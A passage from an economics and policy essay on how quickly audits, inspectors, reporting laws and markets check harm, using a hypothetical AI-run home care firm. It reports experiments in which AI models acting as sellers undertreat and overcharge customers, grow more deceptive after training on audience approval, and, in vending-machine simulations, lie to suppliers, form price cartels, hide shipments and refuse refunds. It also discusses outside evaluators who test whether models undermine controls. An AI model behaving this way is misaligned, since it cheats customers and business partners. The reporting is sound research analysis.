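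| Doubles every three months | 65 | 1,104 |

Human fraud doesn't seem to grow exponentially. In ACFE's survey, the median loss was $100,000 for frauds lasting 7–12 months, $250,000 for those lasting 25–36 months and $800,000 for those lasting 49–60 months. This is a fairly constant amount per month, although the longer frauds may differ from the shorter ones in other ways. A dishonest bookkeeper can steal only from the accounts within reach, but a planning system that profits from short visits can spread to other agencies as fast as its supplier can sell it. Its harm could therefore grow exponentially for a while, though that growth would eventually slow because the number of home care patients is limited.

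Whether AI makes total harm larger or smaller depends on how much it speeds up checking. If AI cuts the doubling time from six months to three, outsiders would have to cut the lag from 24 months to about 15 to keep total harm at 130 units. Cutting the lag to 12 months would halve total harm despite the faster growth.

Software seems to shorten the wait for evidence. In the fraud survey, automated monitoring of transactions caught frauds after a median of 7 months, compared with 12 for tips. But it caught few of the frauds, and those may have been easier to detect. The median time to detection for all frauds fell from 18 months in the 2016 edition to 12 in 2022 and has not improved since. For Wrenfield, a program could compare hospital claims with the company's fall records every night, if Medicare gave it access to both.

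AI could also help conduct stop sooner after a decision. A supplier could correct every copy of a planning system in a day, whereas old cars that needed leaded petrol stayed on the road for years. But Wrenfield might still take months to hire the extra aides that longer visits would require.

The time between a problem becoming public and a decision about it looks hardest to shorten. AI can help write a complaint or draft a rule, but the company still has a right to reply and appeal, and legislators still have to agree. AI therefore seems likely to speed up checking most where outsiders have independent data and the power to act on it at once. Where correcting a harm requires a new law or a long court case, AI will probably speed up the harm more than the correction.

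### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Legislators can shorten part of the lag by making companies report problems quickly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced AI models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows large developers 72 hours.

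If a harm doubles every six months, it makes little difference whether the deadline is 3 days or 15, because the monthly harm grows by only about 5% in the extra 12 days. But Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so even a 24-hour deadline would have been too long to help. Deadlines of this length help most with harms that develop over days or weeks, such as those from a dangerous flaw that other developers' systems might share.

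The deadlines also apply only once a developer knows about an incident, so they can't shorten the wait for the first evidence. They bind only companies that develop advanced models, so Wrenfield would have no duty to report under either law. Its software supplier might have a duty if it developed the underlying model, but a gradual rise in falls among elderly patients probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident.

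## Field studies of auditors, inspectors and competition

A reporting deadline does little good if the report is false. An auditor is often best placed to notice a false report, but the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. Economists in India tested what happens when companies can't choose or pay their auditors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires an auditor, who visits three times, samples the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution board. Auditors need scientific qualifications and must be recertified every two years, and they can lose their certification for a false report. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants typically paid about 24,000 (roughly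 $480), so evidently many auditors weren't taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the board. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire a private auditor. In the control group, 240 plants went on choosing their own. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

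1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

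Near the end, the engineers also rechecked some control plants, whose auditors had no warning of possible rechecks. The table compares the two sets of readings.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the recheck | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

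The reforms removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Before the reforms, auditors had favoured figures just below the limit, which were unlikely to attract attention. For soot and dust, 73% of readings by auditors in the control group fell in the top quarter of the legal range, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Assigned auditors put 39% of their readings there, compared with 14% in the rechecks, so some were probably still inventing figures.

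In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at their other plants, so the reforms didn't work by attracting more honest auditors.

Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the study, reports a 28% reduction. Only the fall in water pollution was statistically significant. The average effect depends partly on a few very dirty control plants. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were real.

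Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is because honest audits changed what plants did only where the plants expected the board to act on them. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's power less than 10% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution of up to 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% of the time when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

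The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered, because every treated plant got all of them. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected the changes to depend on one another. An auditor who was only paid more could still invent the figures. With rechecks alone, auditors would still compete for plants that want a lenient report, and an assigned auditor whom nobody rechecked could take a bribe. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing.

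This gap in the evidence became important when Gujarat adopted only part of the package. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed fee. But according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which funded the study, the board had still not introduced on-site rechecks four years later, and officials gave no reason. Nobody has shown that random assignment keeps auditors honest without rechecks. Two other states considered the reforms but kept letting factories certify themselves. India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

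### Grades in restaurant windows

Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator, but an inspector's findings can also go to customers, who can take their business elsewhere. In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards, marked A, B or C, for restaurants' windows. The inspectors worked for local government, so restaurants couldn't choose a lenient one.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that after restaurants began posting hygiene grade cards, inspection scores rose by about 5%, restaurants' revenue began to depend on their hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. The reported fall in admissions made the cards famous. Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted grading, and officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates that later researchers identified.

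To estimate the cards' effect on health, Jin and Leslie compared the change in Los Angeles with changes in the rest of California and in admissions for other digestive illnesses. The comparison with the rest of the state works only if food poisoning would have followed the same trend in both places without the cards. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader collected many more years of data for *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and found that the trends would have differed. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit southern California in the mid-1990s, mostly because of contamination at a single egg ranch. Cases were already falling when Los Angeles introduced the cards, probably in part because egg producers had tightened their safety rules.

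Neighbouring Orange County never graded its restaurants, yet its salmonella rate fell from 20.3 to 12.0 cases per 100,000 people between 1997 and 1998, while the rate in Los Angeles fell from 20.0 to 16.1. Ho and colleagues then reran the original analysis as if the other southern California counties had introduced grade cards. The estimated drop in hospital admissions was about 24–27%, the same as the estimate for the real cards in Los Angeles.

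In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. They found a pronounced decline in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but no significant decline relative to the rest of southern California. Cases began falling several years before the Los Angeles cards existed, so the outbreak looks like a better explanation than restaurant chains cleaning up their kitchens across the whole region because of the cards. The health benefit remains unproven.

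Ho and colleagues did not dispute the other two results. Customers seem to react to a simple grade from an outsider. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp in San Francisco reduced intended purchases at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning reduced intended purchases by a further 9% and made restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

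Grades can improve without kitchens getting cleaner, though. The share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% in about five years, possibly in part because inspectors disliked ruining a business over one point. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten places and concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for the city's grades to be reliable.

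Grades can also strengthen the incentives that reputation provides. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, but franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation, much as home care agencies sharing one AI model might. Even with these reputational incentives already in place, hygiene improved significantly when grade cards were introduced.

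### When competition helps and when it corrupts

If customers respond to what they can see, competition should improve the visible parts of a service. English hospitals provide some of the best evidence. Nicholas Bloom, Carol Propper, Stephan Seiler and John Van Reenen (2015) interviewed staff at public hospitals to score how well each was managed. They relied on the fact that governments avoid closing hospitals in places where the next election is expected to be close, so those places have more hospitals for reasons that have little to do with management. Simply comparing areas with many and few hospitals could have misled them, because good management might itself affect which hospitals stay open.

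"The Impact of Competition on Management Quality: Evidence from Public Hospitals" estimated that one additional rival raised the management score of a hospital in England by about 0.4 standard deviations. Survival after heart attacks also improved. This is encouraging because people having a heart attack seldom choose their hospital, so the benefit extended beyond the patients hospitals were competing for. The government fixed the price of most treatments at the time, so hospitals could not win patients by being cheaper.

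Competition between English hospitals worked differently in the 1990s, when they negotiated prices with the public bodies that bought care. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) found that competition then shortened waiting times but raised death rates after heart attacks. Buyers could see prices and waiting times, but nobody published the death rates. Wrenfield's price is fixed, but families can't see its true fall rate, so competition might still push it towards quick, friendly visits that do little to prevent falls.

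Competition can do more harm when the customer wants the checker to be lenient. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The state limited what garages could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways left to compete. Lenient tests let drivers keep using cars that polluted the air for everyone else. This is a correlation, and areas with many garages may differ in other ways, but fear of losing customers is a plausible cause.

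Credit ratings may follow the same pattern. The company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting which companies would default. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) disputed the cause, finding that the link with Fitch's market share disappeared once they allowed for differences between industries.

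Strobl and Xia provide more direct evidence that it matters who pays the rater. Their study, as Duflo and colleagues describe it, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed most where the company-paid agency seemed to have the most business at stake.

The theoretical case for markets assumes that buyers know what they are getting. These studies suggest that competition gives paying customers more of what they want and can see. This helps a patient choosing a hospital, but not someone who breathes the exhaust from another person's car. However, in related work, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices even in Gujarat's ordinary market, so a few plants may have valued an honest report, though too few to make the market as a whole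 honest.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Wrenfield's planning system would probably run on a model from a large developer, and in late 2026 two of the largest let outsiders in to examine their work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement that gives staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have this access and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace.

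A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their work is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the work but argued that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

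Both companies selected their own assessors, just as Gujarat's factories did. Anthropic holds that an evaluator should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, which removes the most obvious conflict. But an evaluator also needs access, and the company can withdraw it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff, and cited METR's disclosure that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

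Gyges is right about the authority, since a bank can't dismiss a government supervisor. But METR is better placed than a Gujarat auditor to be candid, because it works with more than one developer and its reputation depends on outsiders believing its reports. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture has a commercial partnership to sell services built on Anthropic's models, so, like Enron's auditor, it may have more to lose by writing a harsh report.

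Rechecking is harder with AI developers than with factories, because a second team would need the same confidential access as the first. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an approach that could help, in which developers make specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. A different evaluator could then repeat a random fifth of those tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat, so the first evaluator would have to work as though any test might be repeated.

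The assessors have considerable freedom to publish. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research negotiated the right to describe publicly the limits on its work, so readers can at least tell when an assessor has seen too little.

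One early report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and listed which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's reason may well be sound, but the redactions mean readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

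Gujarat's auditors sent their readings to a board that could have a factory's electricity cut off. An AI evaluator could similarly give its full report to a government body with a duty of confidentiality and publish a shorter version. This would protect trade secrets without letting the company decide how much of the evidence others see. That body would also need the power to act, because Gujarat's factories ignored even accurate audits when they expected no serious penalty.

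An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A developer will therefore not be able to end the audits when it dislikes the results. But Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, with certified auditors and severe penalties on paper, and auditors still falsely reported more than a quarter of the readings as within the limit.

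If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do in almost every audit market, audit firms that want the work will have a reason to be lenient. Illinois could instead keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them at random, charge developers a fixed fee and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. Auditors may need many months to understand a developer's systems, so assignments should probably last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books. Like the incident-reporting laws, these audits would not cover Wrenfield itself, so an auditor could thoroughly examine the model it uses without learning that the visits now last 35 minutes.

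## Experiments on services whose quality customers cannot judge

A family that hires Wrenfield sees the nurse arrive but can't tell whether the patient needed a longer visit. Economists call such a service a credence good, a term from *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973). Shoppers can inspect a coat before buying it and judge a wine by drinking it, but a driver whose car runs again after a €900 repair still doesn't know whether a €50 repair would have been enough.

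Market discipline depends on customers noticing bad service, so credence goods, whose quality customers cannot judge, are a hard test for it. Researchers have run experiments on such goods with students, taxi drivers, repair shops and dentists, and more recently with language models.

### Three ways to cheat

The seller of a credence good usually diagnoses the problem as well as fixing it. A garage can overtreat by replacing an engine that only needed oil, undertreat by adding oil to an engine that needed replacing, or overcharge by adding oil and billing for a new engine. Only undertreatment leaves the driver with evidence, because the car still doesn't work. A patient's fall at home is much weaker evidence of undertreatment than a car that still doesn't work.

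Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, worked out when a market would keep purely selfish sellers honest. Their result requires that customers are alike, that each one accepts treatment from whoever makes the diagnosis, and that at least one of two protections applies. Under liability, the seller must provide a treatment good enough to solve the problem. Under verifiability, customers can see which treatment they received, so the seller can't bill them for a different one.

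Suppose half of all customers have a serious problem and half a minor one. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only minor problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer. With neither protection, a selfish seller gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges the expensive price. Liability forces the seller to fix serious problems. The seller still charges the higher price for minor ones, but customers expect this, and competition keeps that price down.

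Under verifiability, a seller's honesty depends on the profit margin on each treatment. A seller who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one earns 1 either way and has no reason to lie. A seller who charges 6 and 8 earns 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one, and so gives every customer the cheap one. The customer then pays 6 for a treatment that works half the time, and loses 1 on average.

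Medicare pays Wrenfield a fixed sum per patient, so letting families verify how long each visit lasts wouldn't make longer visits profitable unless a payment or penalty depended on their length.

### Four remedies in the laboratory

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) had 936 students play this market for money, with the same costs and values. Groups of four sellers and four customers traded for 16 rounds. Besides liability and verifiability, the researchers varied whether customers could choose among the four sellers (competition) and whether they could recognize a seller who had treated them before (reputation). Customers never learned how a seller had treated anyone else. The table shows some of the 16 combinations of these conditions.

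| Remedies in force | Customers who bought | Serious problems undertreated | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Competition, reputation and verifiability | 93% | 36% | 46% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% |
| Liability and competition | 99% | Impossible | 92% |

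Liability was the only remedy that worked well on its own. Competition cut the average price from 7.1 to 5.4 and attracted more customers, but sellers treated them no better. Reputation made customers more willing to buy and reduced overcharging, but not undertreatment. One likely reason is that a customer with a minor problem can't catch a seller who undertreats everybody. In related experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, where customers always detected cheating, reputation had a much larger effect.

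Verifiability failed because sellers rarely set equal margins. They most often chose prices of 6 and 8, which would split the gains equally if the seller were honest but let a dishonest seller earn more. Even so, 27% of sellers in the market without remedies gave every customer the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

Liability was perfect in this experiment because the rules made undertreatment impossible. Real courts are less reliable. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a court may be unable to establish whether a patient is still in pain, and that the result of treatment may depend partly on what the patient did. In the example, undertreating a serious problem saves the seller 4. If only one victim in five wins in court, damages have to exceed 20, twice what the treatment was worth, to make undertreatment unprofitable. A firm with few assets might be unable to pay that much.

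### Taxis, computers and teeth

Field experiments have found similar cheating among people who sell such services for a living. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers* (2013), Balafoutas and colleagues studied taxi rides in Athens, varying how much passengers seemed to know and earn. Apparent income made no difference, but drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the way. Passengers who seemed not to know the local fares were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a manipulated bill.

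Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) took faulty computers to repair shops. The average bill was about €70, but it rose by more than 80% when the shop heard that an insurer would pay. Most of the increase came from unnecessary parts and inflated working hours. Wrenfield's patients are in a similar position, because Medicare pays and families have little reason to ask what it is paying for.

In Switzerland, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent the same patient, who needed no treatment, to 180 dentists. He had a superficial cavity, for which Swiss guidelines recommended only brushing and another check a year later, according to The Journalist's Resource. Yet 28% of the dentists recommended treatment. Dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to recommend it, which suggests that some wanted to fill empty appointments, though others may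 have disagreed with the guidelines. Software can serve another customer at almost any time, so an AI-run clinic paid per treatment might always have an incentive to recommend unnecessary treatment.

The number of dentists nearby had no significant effect, and other evidence on competition is mixed. *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which fraud was significantly more common when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed. But *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015) used a German automobile club's tests of garages and found that stronger competition reduced fraud. Garages in financial trouble, or with little concern for their reputation, overcharged more. Perhaps competition reduces fraud when a garage could lose regular customers to its rivals, but increases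 it when the main effect is to lower the profit on each job.

### Language models as sellers

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the students' market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both sellers and customers. They gave the sellers one of three goals or none. The table covers 16-round markets with competition but without liability or verifiability.

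| Sellers | Undertreatment, anonymous sellers | Undertreatment, recognizable sellers | Average price, recognizable sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in 2011 | 73% | 64% | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | Almost 100% | 87% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.1, maximize own payoff | 100% | 100% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.1, maximize both sides' total payoff | 6% | 3% | 3.4 |

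One sentence of instruction moved the model from cheating nearly every customer with a serious problem to cheating almost none. This is encouraging if owners choose the honest instruction, but they may earn less by doing so. Sellers who maximized the total payoff charged less than 4, the average cost of honest treatment, and lost money. Fair sellers earned less than selfish ones. But each market contained only one kind of seller, so the experiment doesn't show which kind would survive in a mixed market.

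Even in the version with no stated goal, the prompt told the model to find a strategy for playing the game and called the two sides Player A and Player B, so this version is not quite a neutral test of the model's character. A model that knew it was treating patients might behave better.

When selfish sellers became recognizable, customers' total earnings fell from 160 to 55, but this is weak evidence about the effect of reputation. Most of the fall probably reflects how many customers happened to have serious problems, since sellers undertreated every serious problem in both cases and prices were similar.

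*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) included human customers playing for real money. The AI seller was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each market lasted one round. Told to maximize its side's payoff, Claude undertreated and overcharged whenever the rules allowed. Only about 30% of human sellers planned to cheat even one customer, far fewer than the 2011 results would suggest. So whether AI sellers are much less honest than people depends a good deal on which people they are compared with.

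Customers seemed to sense the difference. Without liability or verifiability, 66% bought from human sellers but only 44–50% bought from AI sellers. With liability, the share was about 78% for both.

Kind-sounding instructions also failed to fully protect customers. Under liability, Claude overcharged 92% of the time when told to maximize the total payoff, because overcharging only moves money from one player to another and leaves the total unchanged. When customers could verify the treatment, Claude still undertreated about half the serious problems despite being told to care about fairness.

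Erlei then let human sellers hand their decisions to Claude and choose its goal, and most did. They most often chose the total payoff or their own profit as the goal. The table shows which sellers customers chose in the market without liability or verifiability.

| Claude's goal | Share of customers when goals were hidden | Share when goals were disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's own payoff | 53% | 11% |
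| Both sides' total payoff | 20% | 58% |

Disclosure raised the market's efficiency from 52% to 74%, so customers can discipline AI sellers if they know what the software was instructed to do. No human seller can prove their motives this way. But sellers earned most when every AI seller was selfish and customers couldn't see it, so the law might have to require disclosure. The experiment guaranteed that the published instruction was the one in use, but in a real market someone would have to check.

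Disclosure might not help Wrenfield's patients at all, since an instruction to keep the published rate of serious falls low would reassure many families.

### Which AI services are credence goods

Many services combine something that buyers can judge with something they can't.

| Service | What the buyer soon learns | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Legal drafting | Whether the contract is ready on time | Whether a clause will survive a dispute in ten years |
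| Medical advice | Whether the patient feels better | Whether the patient would have recovered anyway |
| Computer security | Whether a known break-in has happened | Whether the defences are good or nobody has attacked |
| Home care | Whether the aide is punctual and kind | Whether a longer visit would have prevented a fall |
| Software | Whether the program does its job | Whether it contains a security flaw |
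| Parcel delivery | Whether the parcel arrived intact | Very little |

The experiments apply best to the first four services and to the hidden part of the fifth. They have little relevance to parcel delivery, where a bad AI-run firm would quickly lose customers.

Whether something is a credence good also depends on the buyer. A large buyer with independent records, such as Medicare, can measure some of the quality that a single family can't judge.

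### A second opinion from another AI

A sceptic could reply that AI will remove the customer's disadvantage, because seeing a second dentist takes time and money, while a patient can show an X-ray to an AI adviser in a minute. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assumed that customers accept treatment from whoever diagnoses them, partly because repeating a diagnosis is expensive. Cheap AI advice would make that assumption less realistic, which would help customers. It would also separate the adviser from the seller, much as many countries stop doctors from profiting from the drugs they prescribe.

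A second opinion could prevent many unnecessary treatments. If 28% of dentists recommend an unnecessary filling and an independent adviser makes the same mistake 28% of the time, both will recommend it only about 8% of the time. The benefit shrinks if the two tend to make the same errors. Expertise may also protect patients. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family, though doctors' families may also be healthier.

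Field evidence is less encouraging. Gottschalk and colleagues varied whether their patient signalled that he was getting a second opinion, but they don't report less unnecessary treatment among their main findings. In a field experiment on repairs that Erlei cites (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2023), online ratings improved customers' outcomes, but letting customers diagnose the fault themselves did not. Ratings show customers how the seller has treated other people, which the students in 2011 never learned.

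An adviser also has to understand the seller's incentives, and GPT-5.1 understood them poorly when it acted as a customer. In one set of single-round markets with verifiability, sellers charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, so they earned more by undertreating. Customers could expect to gain 1 by buying and 1.6 by staying out, yet all of them bought. Erlei and Meub concluded that the AI customers looked mainly at whether prices were low. Newer models may reason better, and a buyer could tell an adviser to check the seller's margins, but real buyers seldom know what a treatment costs the seller.

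Second opinions seem most useful against overtreatment, when the patient has independent evidence such as an X-ray and can still refuse treatment. They help less with overcharging, because an adviser can tell that a bill is high but not whether the mechanic replaced the part. They help even less with undertreatment, because a customer who is told that nothing is wrong has little reason to seek one.

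Wrenfield's patients face undertreatment. A daughter could ask an AI adviser whether 35 minutes is long enough for her father, but the adviser would need information about how steady he is on his feet. If it relied on Wrenfield's own assessment, it would probably reach the same conclusion as Wrenfield. It could give a better answer with his hospital records or a video of him walking down the hallway.

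## Experiments with businesses run by AI agents

Wrenfield's directors asked for profit and a low published fall rate, and their software delivered both. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why such a request can backfire even when the worker is willing. If an employer can measure only some parts of a job, rewarding those parts draws effort away from the others.

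Suppose an aide will work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and divide the time as asked. The company asks for four hours of visits, which it can count, and four hours of spotting hazards in patients' homes, which it can't. The first four hours on either task are worth $50 each and any further hours are worth $20 each, so the day's work is worth $400. The company then adds a bonus of $5 per hour of visits, which persuades the aide to work ten hours. The aide spends all ten on visits, because time spent on hazards earns no bonus. The day's work is now worth $320 (4 × $50 + 6 × $20), which is 20% less than before, even though the aide works two more hours and the company pays $50 more.

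Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can work better than a bonus even when the bonus depends on a perfectly accurate measure. An employer can also give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Both remedies depend on people doing some useful work without a special reward for it. AI agents may do so too, but an owner can easily tell an agent that only one number matters, as happened in several of the experiments below.

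The example also leaves out lying. The aide neglects hazards because time is short, but an agent that invents a competitor's price to bargain with a supplier profits from the lie itself. Extra time or computing power wouldn't remove that incentive.

### Training models to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how training on an audience's approval changes two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 1,024 electronics products, a model wrote two sales pitches from the product description, and 20 simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning pitches. In one version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They repeated the experiment with campaign statements for voters and news posts for social media users.

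GPT-4o, a larger model, measured deception by comparing each message with the original description, biography or article. For instance, it flagged a pitch that advertised a watch case as silicone when the description didn't mention silicone. The table gives the results for the version with comments, tested on new products, candidates and articles.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
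|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception usually rose, although the prompts told the models to be truthful. The clearest case was Qwen on social media, where false posts rose from about 17 to 49 in 1,024. But Llama's social media posts became more accurate and also won more often.

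The sales result is much weaker than El and Zou's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. The 6.3% is the trained model's margin over an even split of customers' choices, not growth in sales. In the run with the 14.0% rise, the number of deceptive pitches went from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. The abstract's election figures also combine results from two different models. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive while winning hardly any more customers, so the training itself may encourage embellishment whether or not it sells.

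El and Zou showed human participants pairs of Llama's pitches, and they chose the trained model's version 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated customers' 55.9%. However, neither group received the product. A real buyer would notice that the watch case wasn't silicone, return it and perhaps leave a bad review. The experiment therefore omits the penalty that works best for ordinary goods, and its results apply more directly to claims that buyers can't check.

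### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests models by having them run businesses. Its *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and manages one vending machine for a year. The model finds wholesalers, bargains with them by e-mail, sets prices and answers complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers ask for refunds. Andon Labs tells the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

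Scores have risen quickly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.3 finished with $35 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best average, $16,484. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, so even the best models are still far from running the machine well.

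Andon Labs also checks the models' e-mails, notes and reasoning for misconduct. Because models often recall prices incorrectly, the company counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up. This test is stricter than using GPT-4o to check sales pitches for unsupported claims.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs described |
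|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

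Some of the lies were elaborate. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were the prices it had been charged. It also claimed that a business relationship of about three weeks had lasted months. In another run, it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 per can of soda when it was paying $1.35. The new supplier matched the false price, which saved 35 cents per can. Grok wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its own notes, which made the deception routine in its later decisions.

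The table offers little evidence that dishonest models earn more. The most profitable of the five never lied, and the least profitable lied to suppliers and refused refunds. But these models differ in many other ways, and a single lie can clearly increase profit. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a model that behaved better than its predecessors also earned less. Measuring how much honesty reduces profit would require a controlled test, such as running the same model with and without an enforced ban on lying. The reduction would probably be much smaller if suppliers could compare quotes with one another.

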